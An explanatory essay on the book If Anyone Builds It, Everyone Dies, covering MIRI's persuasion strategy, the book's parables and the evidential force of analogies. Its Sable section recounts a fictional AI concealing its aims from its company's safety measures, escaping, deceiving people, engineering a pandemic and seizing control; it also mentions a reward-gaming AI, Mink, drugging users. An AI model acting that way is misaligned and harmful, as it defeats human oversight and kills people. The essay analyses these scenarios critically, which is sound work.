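# Parables and plain language in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

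## What is the book, and whom was it written to persuade?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a book for general readers about the danger of building AI that is smarter than people. Little, Brown and Company published the 272-page American edition on September 16, 2025, with the subtitle *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. The British edition is subtitled *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*.

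Both authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky co-founded it and has written about smarter-than-human AI for more than twenty years. Soares, its president, worked at Microsoft and Google before entering the field, and has published technical work on how an AI could learn human values and make decisions.

For most of its history, MIRI did research rather than publicity. MIRI (2025) dates the research phase from 2000 to about 2022 and says its aim was to make it possible to build such AI without catastrophe. Yudkowsky came to think that this would not succeed in time. Jakub Kraus recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) that Yudkowsky announced on April 1, 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". By 2024 MIRI had made policy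 and communications its top focus, and the book is the largest product of that change. In a July 2025 newsletter with the same title as the book, MIRI called it the institute's "major attempt to warn the policy world and the general public about AI". Nobody at MIRI expected to profit from the book, and MIRI told its donors that by the end of 2025 the costs of producing and promoting it had far exceeded the income.

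### The claim and its condition

Yudkowsky and Soares write that if any company or group builds an artificial superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything remotely like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. They add that they do not mean this as hyperbole. The title keeps the "if" but drops the qualifications about techniques and understanding, so anyone who has seen only the cover has read a stronger claim than the one they defend. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares whether superhuman AI would kill us all, he began his answer with both qualifications.

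The claim does not cover an AI built by other methods after people had come to understand such systems far better. MIRI does want that to happen eventually. In a strategy document from the year before the book, it described never building smarter-than-human systems as a tragic waste of potential. But "anything remotely like" is vague, and a reader cannot tell from the thesis alone how far the methods would have to change before the prediction no longer applied.

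The authors' forecast of extinction is also conditional on someone building the AI. Soares told Max Raskin, in Raskin's *Interview with Nate Soares*, that the book is not titled *We All Die* and that he sees plenty of hope that world leaders will shut the work down, though he also gave dying from AI as his "top guess". He was close to certain about the conditional itself, calling it an easy, "slam dunk" argument, though short of 100%. He said he would be proved wrong if an AI that exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks ran for five years and people were still alive. His best guess was that such a system would need about a week to take over. His claim is therefore definite, but testing it would require building the AI he wants to forbid.

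The authors claim to foresee an outcome, but not the particular route to it. Their model is Leo Szilard, the physicist who realised in 1933 that nuclear chain reactions were possible. MIRI's *Why write a book about superhuman AI as an extinction threat?* presents him as someone who saw a turn in history before anyone else could. Soares told Raskin that Szilard could have predicted something like nuclear weapons, but would have struggled to predict that the United States would have them in 1945.

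### The terms the argument needs

In the book, *superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task. Soares complained to Raskin that AI companies now use the word for much less, something like a slightly better Google search. A reader who understands the word as the companies use it will find the book's thesis absurd.

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a list of numbers called *weights*. A large system has hundreds of billions of weights, sometimes trillions, and engineers do not choose their values. They start with more or less random numbers and adjust them through a procedure called *gradient descent*. The network attempts a task, such as predicting the next word of a text, and the training program measures the error. The program then works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced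 the error, and moves the weight a tiny step in that direction. It repeats this many times on more text.

The result is a network that performs well but is made of numbers that its makers cannot read as they would read ordinary code. When a Microsoft chatbot threatened a *New York Times* reporter, no programmer could find and delete the faulty line, because there was no such line. Yudkowsky and Soares summarize this as "grown, not crafted", the title of their second chapter. Gradient descent is one of the few technical ideas they explain in the printed text, so MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 2*, a page on the book's companion website, lists it among the questions that the website can skip.

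*Alignment* means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, and the authors think that gradient descent cannot achieve it. Gradient descent adjusts an AI's weights only to improve its performance. Pursuing goals helps an AI perform better on many tasks, so training tends to produce AIs that pursue goals. But the makers cannot choose those goals, and the authors consider it vanishingly unlikely that they would turn out to be compatible with human welfare. The AI would not have to hate people to kill them. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the journalist Kelsey Piper gives examples of how people could die as a side effect. An AI might want the atmosphere's oxygen for another purpose, generate a great deal of waste heat, or act to make sure that nobody builds a rival AI.

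The first of the book's three parts lays out that chain of reasoning and argues that humans would lose any conflict with a superintelligence. The second part tells one possible extinction story, about a fictional AI called Sable. The third, which Lincoln Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* calls a "so what should we do?" section, proposes an international halt to developing superintelligence. Governments would enforce the halt by keeping track of every data center, much as they enforce nuclear non-proliferation treaties. Short parables open the chapters throughout the book.

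### The readers MIRI had in mind

Yudkowsky and Soares hope to rally "enough key decision-makers and regular people to take AI seriously". This reflects a plan that MIRI (2024) had set out more than a year before publication, which was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI cared most about policymakers and their staff because they could pass such measures. It judged that some of them lacked the background to verify its claims, so it also wanted to reach the people they ask for advice, particularly those with experience in national security. It did not expect to win over a supermajority of officially recognised AI experts and did not think it had to. It wanted to reach the general public because elected officials like to please their constituents, and regulation becomes more likely the more the public calls for it.

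MIRI also wanted to keep talking with deeply technical people, who were its most committed advocates and, in its view, the only people who could hold it to a high standard. This is a little at odds with the book, because MIRI put its biggest effort into persuading readers who, by its own account, could not hold it to that standard.

The tone was also deliberate. Several people had advised MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic and save up credibility. The manager replied that many other organisations were already doing this, some with staff who agreed with MIRI in private but watered the message down in public. The manager also thought that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them, and that a moderate message could not motivate action as drastic as MIRI was asking for. MIRI wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice in politics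 without sounding extreme.

Soares announced the book in May 2025 in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*. He gave MIRI's view of the problem by quoting his colleague Rob Bensinger, who wrote that humanity was racing toward disaster because "not enough people are aware of the danger" and because some of those who were aware worried about "looking silly" if they spoke out.

These are different problems, and an explanation of AI helps with only one of them. Someone who already believes in the danger but keeps quiet about it needs to see that respectable people will say it aloud, which helps explain the effort that went into endorsements. MIRI advertised advance praise from Jack Shanahan, a retired three-star general; Jon Wolfsthal, who advised the Obama administration on nuclear security; and the Nobel-winning economist Ben Bernanke, among others. Shanahan describes himself in his endorsement as skeptical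 that AI's current path leads to human extinction, which makes it an odd choice to support the book's thesis. But it suits the aim of reaching people who keep quiet, because a general who doubts the conclusion and still wants people to take it seriously makes the subject safer to raise at work.

Soares makes a related argument about individual conversations in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He argues that listeners pick up on social cues. If a speaker seems ashamed of believing that AI will kill everyone, they treat the belief as shameful, and if the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious threat, they are more likely to do the same. One person who had helped with the drafts commented under Soares's announcement that the text had to be simple enough for readers to feel that their neighbors and political leaders could understand it too. On this view, plain language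 also changes what readers expect other people to know.

In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, a former high school English teacher describes the problem somewhat differently. The writer sees the main obstacle as apathy rather than ignorance or embarrassment, and a clear explanation might not overcome apathy.

MIRI offered little evidence for any of this. Soares was generalising from his own conversations. In 2024 MIRI conceded that it found the effectiveness of op-eds, podcasts and interviews hard to measure. At the end of 2025, after the book came out, it told donors that it needed to hire someone to find out which arguments and kinds of communication worked. The book's theory of persuasion may well be right, but the authors relied on experience and judgment when they wrote it.

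### Cutting it down

The 2024 plan called for "a short, powerful book for general audiences" and a detailed online reference for the nuance and complexity that the book would have to leave out. So the omissions that later annoyed some reviewers were planned from the start. MIRI's communications team assembled the reference, a large website with pages for each chapter.

The book came to about 60,000 words and took more than a year. A commenter under Soares's announcement who had helped with the book described the authors and their colleagues as "relentlessly paring and grinding" the text to make it accessible. The helper had followed the subject for years, but until reading an early draft had never understood step by step how the way AIs are trained leads to the strange drives they might develop. The authors also accepted the delays of a conventional publisher. When a commenter asked why they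 would hold back a finished book for four months if the threat was so close, a MIRI employee answered that this was about as fast as publishing goes and that a self-published book would have reached far fewer people. The authors needed to reach people who would not hear of the book from a friend on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this debate takes place.

LessWrong also hosts the writing for which Yudkowsky was best known, the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning and AI. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* puts them at 1.2 to 1.4 million words, at least twenty times the length of the book. The reviewer wanted a simple and clear version of the argument for a near-outsider, and mostly found it in the book. Soares warned regular readers of the forum that the content would not surprise them, but he thought the wording was better than any he and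 Yudkowsky had managed before. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, agrees that the book is more accessible than the authors' earlier work but finds it "significantly less coherent", with premises that they do not fully explain.

It is only partly known how Yudkowsky and Soares divided the writing. Piper credits Soares with "about half the work" of turning Yudkowsky's polarizing and very wordy style into something readable, and adds in a footnote that no one did the other half. The remark is a joke, though Piper has argued with Yudkowsky for years. Soares told Raskin that they had worked with an editor and that Yudkowsky probably came up with the title. He said it may have begun as a phrase inside a chapter, and that they briefly planned to use it as the chapter's title. He did not say who drafted which chapters.

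Soares said that most of the thought experiments were Yudkowsky's and some were his own. Yudkowsky had more practice at teaching through invented stories than at writing conventional books. Years earlier he had worked for months on a book about rationality, but test readers found the drafts unexciting. He suspected that his energy had gone into the very long Harry Potter fan fiction he was writing in his time off. Piper gives that story much of the credit for creating the field of AI safety research.

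## How do the parables and the Sable story work?

Yudkowsky and Soares usually tell a short story, then explain its point in ordinary prose. In Part I, each parable prepares the reader for one premise of the argument. In Part II, they mostly stop explaining and tell one long story, about an AI called Sable, in which all the premises operate together.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that nearly every chapter either opens with an allegory or is itself a story. They founded an AI company, Mechanize, and are among the book's harshest critics, but they support the complaint with word counts. In the chapter arguing that AIs will not share human goals, they found a roughly 800-word dialogue between aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company.

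The first eleven chapters lean on these stories and comparisons:

| Chapter | Title | Main story or comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humanity's Special Power | Gods play a game with the species of Earth |
| 2 | Grown, Not Crafted | Reading an AI's weights is like reading a person's DNA |
| 3 | Learning to Want | A chess program acts as though it wants to win |
| 4 | You Don't Get What You Train For | Two aliens watch early humans; Galvanic trains Mink |
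| 5 | Its Favorite Things | Birds care about the number of stones in a nest |
| 6 | We'd Lose | Aztecs face soldiers with guns |
| 7–9 | Realization; Expansion; Ascension | Sable |
| 10 | A Cursed Problem | Space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security |
| 11 | An Alchemy, Not a Science | Alchemists who claim to know how to make gold |

Some of these stories are true. The main anecdote in chapter 3 is about o1, an OpenAI model being tested on its hacking skills. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the programmers had forgotten to start one of the servers, and o1 found a way to start it and finished the task. Part III also draws more on history than on invention. Books That Slay's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies Summary and Analysis* mentions leaded gasoline, which spread despite early signs of danger, and Vesna Vulović, who survived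 a fall from an airplane and serves as an example of hope.

### A game between gods

Chapter 1 opens with an invitation to imagine something and a warning that "nothing like this ever happened, it being just a parable". The warning is useful because readers know at once that there is no point in disputing the facts, but Transformer's *Book Review* quotes it as an example of needless self-reference.

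In the story, gods play a game to see whose creatures will dominate the Earth. Each god sponsors a family of species, such as tigers, redwoods, fish or bacteria. About two million years ago, the god of the hominids, the family of apes that includes humans, announces that it needs only a few more moves to win.

The other gods look over the board and cannot see why. The scorpion god points out that hominids have no armor, claws or poison. The whale god says they don't even have the biggest brains. When the hominid god predicts that its creatures will walk on the Moon, the redwood god asks where in the animal's metabolism the rocket fuel will come from. It says an ape that thinks very hard will still be stuck on the ground. A bacteria god adds that in the billions of years the game has been going on, brains have not been much of an advantage so far.

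The hominids stand for AI, and their brains for AI's intelligence. The missing claws and poison stand for the hands and weapons that a computer program lacks. The doubting gods stand for people who judge what AI could do by the physical means it has today. The redwood god's objection matters most to the argument. It assumes that a creature has to grow whatever it uses, but humans got to the Moon using fuel they made outside their bodies. Yudkowsky and Soares return to this point in chapter 6, where they answer people who doubt that an AI inside a computer could affect the physical world.

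The parable is meant to show that intelligence can make up for almost any other disadvantage. The chapter then defines intelligence as the ability to predict the world and steer it toward a chosen outcome. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review*, a long and mostly favorable summary of the book, notes that under this definition a mind can be very good at steering no matter what outcome it steers toward. The parable covers only the steering. The gods never discuss what hominids want, and the book doesn't explain why that would be a problem until chapters 3 to 5.

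### Two aliens guess at a treat

Chapter 4 opens with a dialogue between two aliens watching the Earth from above while the ancestors of modern humans are still hunting and gathering. The aliens can see which behavior helps these animals survive and have children, and they use this to try to predict what the animals will most enjoy once they can make any food they like.

Josie (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies Chapters 3 and 4*, student notes for a course at Bucknell University, writes that the alien has to guess blindly and does not think of ice cream. A big piece of meat would have been a sensible guess, since nothing in the evidence suggested frozen cream.

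Here natural selection stands for gradient descent, and the early humans stand for an AI in training. Ice cream stands for whatever a powerful AI would choose to fill the world with, and the alien stands for an engineer. The alien knows how the process works and what it rewards, and can watch the early humans for as long as it likes, but it still can't tell what they will want when their circumstances change.

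The exposition after the dialogue explains why. Prehistoric people who looked for energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but natural selection could not give them a desire for energy itself, so it favored people who liked the taste of sugar. For a long time, that taste led people to energy-rich food, because sweet food was nearly always nourishing. Then people learned to make sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy, and many of them chose it.

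Mowshowitz explains the general idea using letters as variables. Engineers want Y and train for X, their best attempt to measure Y. Training produces an AI with a bundle of drives, A, B, C, D and E, that add up to X under the conditions of training. If the conditions change so that A no longer leads to X, the AI still pursues A. The aliens' conversation is about this gap between X and the drives. Better measurement of what people want would close only the other gap, between Y and X.

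Chance also plays a part. A peacock's tail makes the bird easier for predators to see and slows its escape, and nobody who knew only the rules of natural selection would have predicted it. The authors use this example to argue that an AI's preferences will be hard to predict, as well as different from what its makers intended. The whole argument relies on an analogy between evolution and training, and critics dispute whether the two are similar enough.

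### Mink

After the aliens, the same chapter tells a more familiar story, in which a company called Galvanic has trained an AI called Mink to delight its users and keep them paying for the service. In place of a debate, the authors describe several versions of what Mink might come to want and what it would do if it became powerful enough to get it.

They begin with the case most favorable to Galvanic, which they label "zero complications". Training works, and Mink wants what the company rewarded, which is for users to express delight. A chatbot with little power pursues this by being pleasant and helpful. A very powerful one has other options, and AI Frontiers gives the example of drugging people so that they express happiness. The AI has not misunderstood anything in this example, because Galvanic rewarded signs of delight and drugged people produce many of them.

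In the next version, a minor complication leaves Mink's preference slightly off target. Something artificial could now satisfy it better than a human being, by giving the same signs more reliably. With further complications, Mink ends up wanting something that has as little to do with happy customers as sucralose does with nutrition, and the world it would make has no place for people.

Mink is plainly an AI and Galvanic an AI company, but the order of the cases needs explaining. A reader who has just met the two aliens may think that careful engineers could avoid the ice cream problem. The first case assumes that they do, so Mink gets exactly the goal its makers trained into it, and the result is still terrible. The complications come after this best case has failed, and each one makes the failure stranger. The premise is that successful training would not be enough and that engineers should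 not expect even that much success.

The authors do not claim that any of the versions is likely in detail. As Mowshowitz says, an AI that wants bizarre things makes a poor story, and people tend to tell stories about wicked executives and presidents instead. With Mink, the authors try to make a bizarre preference easy to follow by starting from an ordinary one and changing it a little at a time.

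### The birds and their stones

Chapter 5 opens with the Correct-Nest aliens, intelligent birds that care intensely about the number of stones in a nest. Johnson (2026) explains in *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'* that the correct numbers are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on. A human reader will recognise these as primes, but the birds do not think of them mathematically. To them, a correct number simply feels right, much as "2 + 2 = 4" feels right to people, and a nest with the wrong number is a moral tragedy. The story goes on for several pages, and the birds never find out why they care.

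The birds in the parable stand for people. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states the moral on page 82, in a passage that a commenter quotes in the *IABIED misc discussion thread* on LessWrong. Most intelligent species, the authors write, would probably not choose a civilization in which every home contained a large prime number of stones, because there are so many other things to want. In the same way, most powerful AIs "would not choose to build a future full of happy, free people". Johnson reverses the mapping and takes the birds to stand for the AI, which might come to value something as odd as an arrangement of stones and pursue it "with destructive competence". That is a natural reading after chapter 4, which is about strange preferences.

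The stones stand for human happiness and freedom. The reader begins the chapter as an outsider who finds the birds' concern arbitrary and has no intention of counting stones. The AI would see people the same way, with nothing against their happiness and no reason to produce it. On the next page, Yudkowsky and Soares make the reversal explicit, saying that an AI with alien purposes would be no more likely to create a future of flourishing people by chance than humans would be to put a prime number of stones in all their houses.

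The premise is that a very particular outcome will not happen by accident. The authors compare it with predicting that your next lottery ticket will not win. The commenter who quotes the passage calls this a "counting argument", in which an outcome is improbable because it is one of very many possible outcomes. The commenter agrees that a small target is easier to miss than a large one, but objects that this alone does not show that an AI's makers will miss it.

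Collier points to the passage that follows the bird parable. "In a sense, that's all there is to it," the authors write, adding that they could end the chapter there if people didn't find the conclusion hard to accept. They then consider several ways humans might still survive, for example as workers, trading partners or pets. They offer their replies to these possibilities as extra help for readers who remain unconvinced, so the parable makes much more of chapter 5's argument than an opening anecdote normally would.

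### Doubters, strange places and morals

In the parables about gods, aliens and birds, a character is often confident about something the reader knows to be false. No one has to argue with the redwood god, because every reader has heard of the Moon landings, or with the alien, because every reader has heard of ice cream. When the subject turns to AI, the reader may then feel some discomfort at sounding like the redwood god.

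The Aztec comparison in chapter 6 relies on the same hindsight. Johnson quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's description of a gun as an Aztec warrior might have understood it, "a stick where they point it at you and you die". A warrior who dismissed this as absurd would have been reasoning well from everything he knew. Transformer quotes their expectation that a superintelligence would use "weird technology that we didn't even think was possible". The Aztec comparison lets them make that point without naming the technology.

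The strange settings also let readers judge a question before they notice that their own values are at stake. Most people have strong feelings about human happiness and find it hard to imagine a capable mind that is indifferent to it, but few have any feelings about the number of stones in a nest. The authors therefore use a planet of birds to ask how likely it is that two species will care about the same thing.

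The book then states the moral in plain prose so that readers don't have to guess what the story was for, although Johnson's reading of the birds suggests that some will settle on an interpretation before they get there. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* is friendlier to the method than most critics are. The reviewer, who has no technical background, found that the parables gave "intuition and a concrete visualization" to the explanations that followed, and thinks that critics who dislike them have forgotten who the book is for.

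Yudkowsky was already writing parables like this in 2008, when he published *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps*. Its Pebblesorting People closely resemble the birds. They agree that nothing in the world is more important than sorting pebbles into correct heaps, but they cannot explain what makes a heap correct. The narrator suggests that their passion for sorting may have begun as an accident of runaway sexual selection, in which a trait and the preference for it reinforce each other over generations. Biologists offer the same explanation for the peacock's tail, which appears in chapter 4 of the book.

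In the older story, too, the correct heaps contain prime numbers of pebbles, and Yudkowsky leaves readers to notice this. Some of the Pebblesorters are sure that a sufficiently intelligent AI would see which heaps were correct and build those, but the reader can tell that it would build them only if it happened to care about primes. Yudkowsky wrote that story for people already following his essays on morality. When he and Soares wrote for a general audience in 2025, they kept the primes, replaced the heaps with nests, and put the moral directly after the story.

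The confident doubter is at least as old. In *The Simple Truth*, Yudkowsky's earlier story about a shepherd who counts his sheep with pebbles, a visitor named Mark argues at length that reality depends on what people believe. He ends by stepping off a cliff, a harsher fate than that of the gods in chapter 1.

### Sable in three chapters

The Sable story begins on page 115 and takes up about a fifth of the book, according to cipher's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review part 2*. SuperSummary's study guide gives the fullest outline.

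In "Realization", which is set in the near future, a company called Galvanic has just finished training an AI called Sable. Sable has a long-term memory like a person's, reasons in lists of numbers rather than words, and thinks better the more computers it runs on. Galvanic lets it work overnight on difficult mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which was unsolved when the book came out. Sable runs for 16 hours on 200,000 specialised AI chips. During the night it concludes that it could get more of what it wants if Galvanic did not control it, and the company's safety measures fail to catch this. In the morning the engineers are pleased with the mathematics, and some days later Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers.

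"Expansion" covers the following months and years. Copies of Sable at different companies begin to work together, and Sable escapes from Galvanic and acquires its own money and computers. It also uses people, paying some and deceiving others. It wants to become more intelligent but faces an alignment problem of its own, because gradient descent would change its goals and it does not yet understand itself well enough to make the improvements by hand. It also worries about competitors and holds back other companies' AI projects.

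Then a contagious disease designed by Sable spreads around the world and gives people cancer. Only AI can devise treatments quickly enough, so humanity uses every available chip to run a version of Sable. Within six months a tenth of the world's population is dead. Robots take over the work of the dead, and opposition to automation disappears. Near the end of the chapter the authors address the reader, whose AI doctor has just diagnosed them with cancer.

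In "Ascension", three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable comes to understand how its own mind works. It can now make itself smarter without changing what it wants, and each improvement helps it make the next, so it soon becomes a superintelligence. Within about a week of experiments it has molecular machines far better than anything in biology, and it uses them to build factories and fusion reactors that multiply until their heat boils the oceans. The authors think Sable would probably kill the remaining humans deliberately, but its construction alone would be enough to kill them. The Earth becomes raw material for computers and space probes. At the end, distant aliens find their way blocked by galaxies Sable has already taken, and wish humans had never existed.

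Each stage of the Sable story depends on an idea from Part I. Galvanic cannot see what Sable wants because Sable was grown rather than crafted. Sable's trouble with self-improvement is the problem from chapter 4, which Sable takes more seriously than Galvanic does. In chapter 8, Sable acts on the physical world through money and people, as chapter 6 says an AI could. The boiling oceans illustrate the indifference that chapter 5 describes.

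Sable becomes a superintelligence only in the last of the three chapters. AI Frontiers points out that for most of the story it is closer to a "moderately genius human" that can copy itself, think quickly and work without rest. Humanity has effectively lost before the last chapter, by the end of "Expansion". The scenario therefore makes a stronger claim than the book's title, because an AI well short of superintelligence is enough to take control.

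### One path among many

"The scenario we describe in Part II isn't a prediction," the authors write in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's companion website. They explain that each choice in a story may look plausible alone, but a particular path becomes very unlikely after only a few choices. If a story depends on ten independent events, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance of all ten is about 11%.

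This would ruin the scenario as a prediction of events. But this isn't a problem if, as the authors believe, nearly every other path leads to the same place. They illustrate the point with several everyday comparisons. Nobody can say how each molecule of an ice cube will move in hot water, but the ice will melt. A person playing against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, can't predict its moves. "That you will lose is, ultimately, an easy call," they write in the coda to Part II. They also say there that the ending is the only part of the story they mean as a prediction.

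They tried to build this into the plot. At several points they list different things Sable could do next, without insisting on one. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, another page on the website, they say that ten or a hundred stories might have been more convincing, but that they had neither the time nor the space for more than one.

The authors made many of the other choices for storytelling reasons. They set the story in the near future because that takes fewer invented details, and they say this does not mean they expect such events soon. The website's index for Part II gives a short reason for each decision. Galvanic is fairly careful "to provide a challenge to Sable", but not careful enough, "in part because it's realistic". The authors give the same reason for having only one AI as smart as Sable. They describe the ending, unlike the plot, as their "actual best guess" about what is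 physically possible.

They also slowed the story down. According to *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could have jumped from the beginning of chapter 7 to the events of chapter 9. The authors consider that entirely plausible but thought readers would not. As an example of how real events can be harder to believe than fiction, they give a headline in which an AI company launches a pornographic anime companion and wins a Defense Department contract while its chatbot is calling itself Adolf Hitler. They say this happened with xAI and its chatbot, Grok, and that nobody would have accepted it in a story about Galvanic.

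They call the resulting story "more plausible, and thus less realistic". This admission is candid but slightly awkward, because the scenario is meant to help people imagine the danger, and the authors have adjusted it to what people already find easy to imagine.

Each parable isolates one premise, and a reader who accepts all the premises may still not see how they add up to a catastrophe. The gods' game, for example, has been going on for billions of years and has no steps that an AI could follow. The Sable story has a sequence of events, with dates, institutions and people making decisions, so it gives some answer to how a catastrophe would actually happen. It also shows that nobody at Galvanic has to be wicked or especially stupid for that to happen. The authors say on the website that some people find the danger "a lot more real" when they picture one particular path to ruin.

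That seems to have worked on cipher, a doubtful reader who had many complaints about the early chapters but found the book's general thrust easier to accept after Sable. One commenter in the LessWrong thread had the opposite reaction. They already agreed with the book and thought the argument before the story was "very tight", but could not picture the skeptic whom the story would convince. They also thought that security staff would have noticed some of Sable's activity. Nobody can object to the Correct-Nest aliens in that way. A detailed scenario is easier to picture, but it also gives readers more specific claims to doubt.

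The authors answer that the details are replaceable. A video version of the story offers a small test of this, and AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the changes made for it. The producers cut several plot points to fit the story and the book's main arguments into 40 minutes. They also changed some of Sable's abilities to make it more like existing AI.

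On the website, Yudkowsky and Soares invite anyone who finds Sable unpersuasive to write an equally detailed story in which things go well. In their experience, such stories make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. A reader who thinks alignment is fairly easy won't see easy alignment as a flaw in the story, and would have to go back to chapter 4 to settle the matter. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, saying that the arguments in Part I "ultimately carry the case", so Sable serves to make those arguments vivid.

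### A ladder in the dark

Toward the end, the book uses a much shorter image, in which the AI companies are climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the one below it, from $10 billion to $50 billion, $250 billion and then $1.25 trillion, except the top rung, which pays nothing. If anyone reaches the top, "the ladder explodes and kills everyone", and nobody knows which rung it is. Transformer quotes the passage at length and calls it haunting.

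The rungs stand for successively more capable AI systems, with superintelligence at the top. The darkness represents the fact that no one can tell in advance which system will be fatal. This parable has no aliens or foolish gods, and the companies have a sensible reason to climb, because every rung so far has paid and the next one probably will too.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they do not know whether the next rung is the last, but they warn against treating that uncertainty as permission to continue: "If we can't stop climbing while uncertainty remains, we predictably die." If each new rung had a 10% chance of being the top, someone who climbed one rung would probably be fine, but the chance of having reached the top would be about 41% after five rungs, 65% after ten and 88% after twenty.

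The explosion also kills the people who stayed on the ground. A company that stops alone gives up the next payment and is no safer if its rivals keep climbing, so the authors want governments to get everyone off the ladder together.

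## Can a parable or an invented scenario support a conclusion about AI?

In an argument, a story can illustrate a claim, show that something is possible, expose a mistake in reasoning, or give evidence that something is likely. A parable that does one of these well may be useless for another.

Illustration is the least disputed use of an invented scenario. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996), few people object to imagined cases that clarify a complicated state of affairs or help someone learn. But an illustration doesn't support the claim it illustrates, since Mink would illustrate the book's theory of training just as well if the theory were wrong.

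One coherent story is enough to show that something is possible. According to the philosopher Rachel Cooper, a person doing a thought experiment answers a series of "what if" questions and adjusts their picture of the world to fit. The scenario is possible if that picture stays consistent, and impossible if it ends in contradiction. The story of the Correct-Nest birds passes this test because it describes intelligent creatures that care about prime numbers of stones, and does so without contradicting itself. So it can't be a truth of logic that every intelligent creature comes to value happiness. *Counting arguments and AI*, a critique of the case for inevitable doom, accepts this point and calls the thesis that intelligence and final goals can vary independently "basically inoffensive".

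People do misjudge what is consistent, though. The Roman poet Lucretius argued that space must be infinite, because someone at its supposed edge could throw a spear, and either the spear would fly on or something beyond the edge would stop it. That seemed sound until people learned how a space could be finite without having an edge, like a circle. The same worry applies to Sable's molecular machines, because a reader who sees no contradiction in them may not know enough chemistry.

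Judith Thomson's violinist story, from 1971, is a well-known example of a story that exposes a bad inference. Music lovers break into your home while you sleep and connect you to an unconscious violinist, who will die unless you stay attached for nine months. The violinist is innocent and has a right to life, but it doesn't seem to follow that you must stay. An argument that moves straight from a fetus's right to life to the wrongness of abortion therefore needs another premise. In chapter 1, the redwood god's mistake about rocket fuel casts doubt on a similar inference about an AI without hands, though there might be some other reason why an AI on a server couldn't hurt anyone. The gods are invented, but the example doesn't depend on them, because the Moon landings really happened.

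It is much harder to learn how likely something is from an invented story, because the author decides what happens. If a novelist makes a die land on six ten times in a row, the reader learns nothing about how likely that is with a real die.

### How an analogy supports a conclusion

A story can still bear on what is likely if it resembles something real closely enough for a conclusion to carry over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of such an argument:

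1. Two things, S and T, are known to be alike in some ways.
2. Q is true of S as well.
3. So Q, or something close to it, is true of T too.

An argument by analogy draws a conclusion about one thing, the target, from its similarities to another, the source. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and the support for it can be strong or close to nothing. The support is strong when engineers predict stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because the equations for the two problems match. It is much weaker in an argument the philosopher Thomas Reid made in 1785. He noted that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and concluded that it was "not unreasonable to think" they had inhabitants.

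You can't tell a good analogy from a bad one by counting similarities. Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same color as," applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with," applied to line segments. Swans of the same color gather in groups, but nobody expects congruent lines to do so, because the similarity has nothing to do with grouping.

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed stricter tests in 1966. The shared features must be causally connected with Q in the source, and the target must not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. The causal test is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways lightning resembled the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, such as its color and its crooked path. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he predicted that it would attract lightning, though he had no causal theory to explain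 why. He didn't regard the matter as settled, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made."

As a rule of thumb, an analogy is weaker the less anyone knows about the two cases, and more plausible the more modest its conclusion. Darwin thought the analogy with breeding domestic animals, along with other facts, made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree" and therefore worth testing against the evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI's mature preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours. An analogy good enough to make a hypothesis worth testing could be far too weak to support a conclusion that strong.

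### The stones without the birds

The story that The Spectator's *The end is nigh* describes as a "six-page lesson about alien birds" fits the standard form fairly well:

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Humans and most other intelligent species | Powerful AIs built by something like current methods |
| What someone else cares about | A prime number of stones in every home | A future full of happy, free people |
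| Known likeness | Able to steer toward many different outcomes | Able to steer toward many different outcomes |
| Further feature | They don't choose the stones | They won't choose the happy people |

The part of the parable that matters to the argument is true, since humans do not keep prime numbers of stones in their houses. They have nothing against the stones but have never had a reason to want them. The conclusion applies to an AI only if the AI has also had no reason to want what humans want.

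AI companies train their systems on an enormous amount of human writing and then reward the behavior that people approve of, whereas nobody tried to make people care about stones in nests, and no child grew up reading books by birds on the subject. This difference seems relevant, but Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the rewards will produce some strange drive that only resembles the intended one. That is the argument of chapter 4, so the parable depends on that chapter and can't give it independent support.

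Stated without the story, the argument has four premises:

1. A capable agent brings about the outcomes it prefers and has no reason to bring about others.
2. Only a small fraction of possible preferences would lead an agent to make a future full of happy, free people.
3. Current methods will not reliably produce an AI with preferences in that small fraction.
4. People would not survive as a by-product of whatever the AI did instead.

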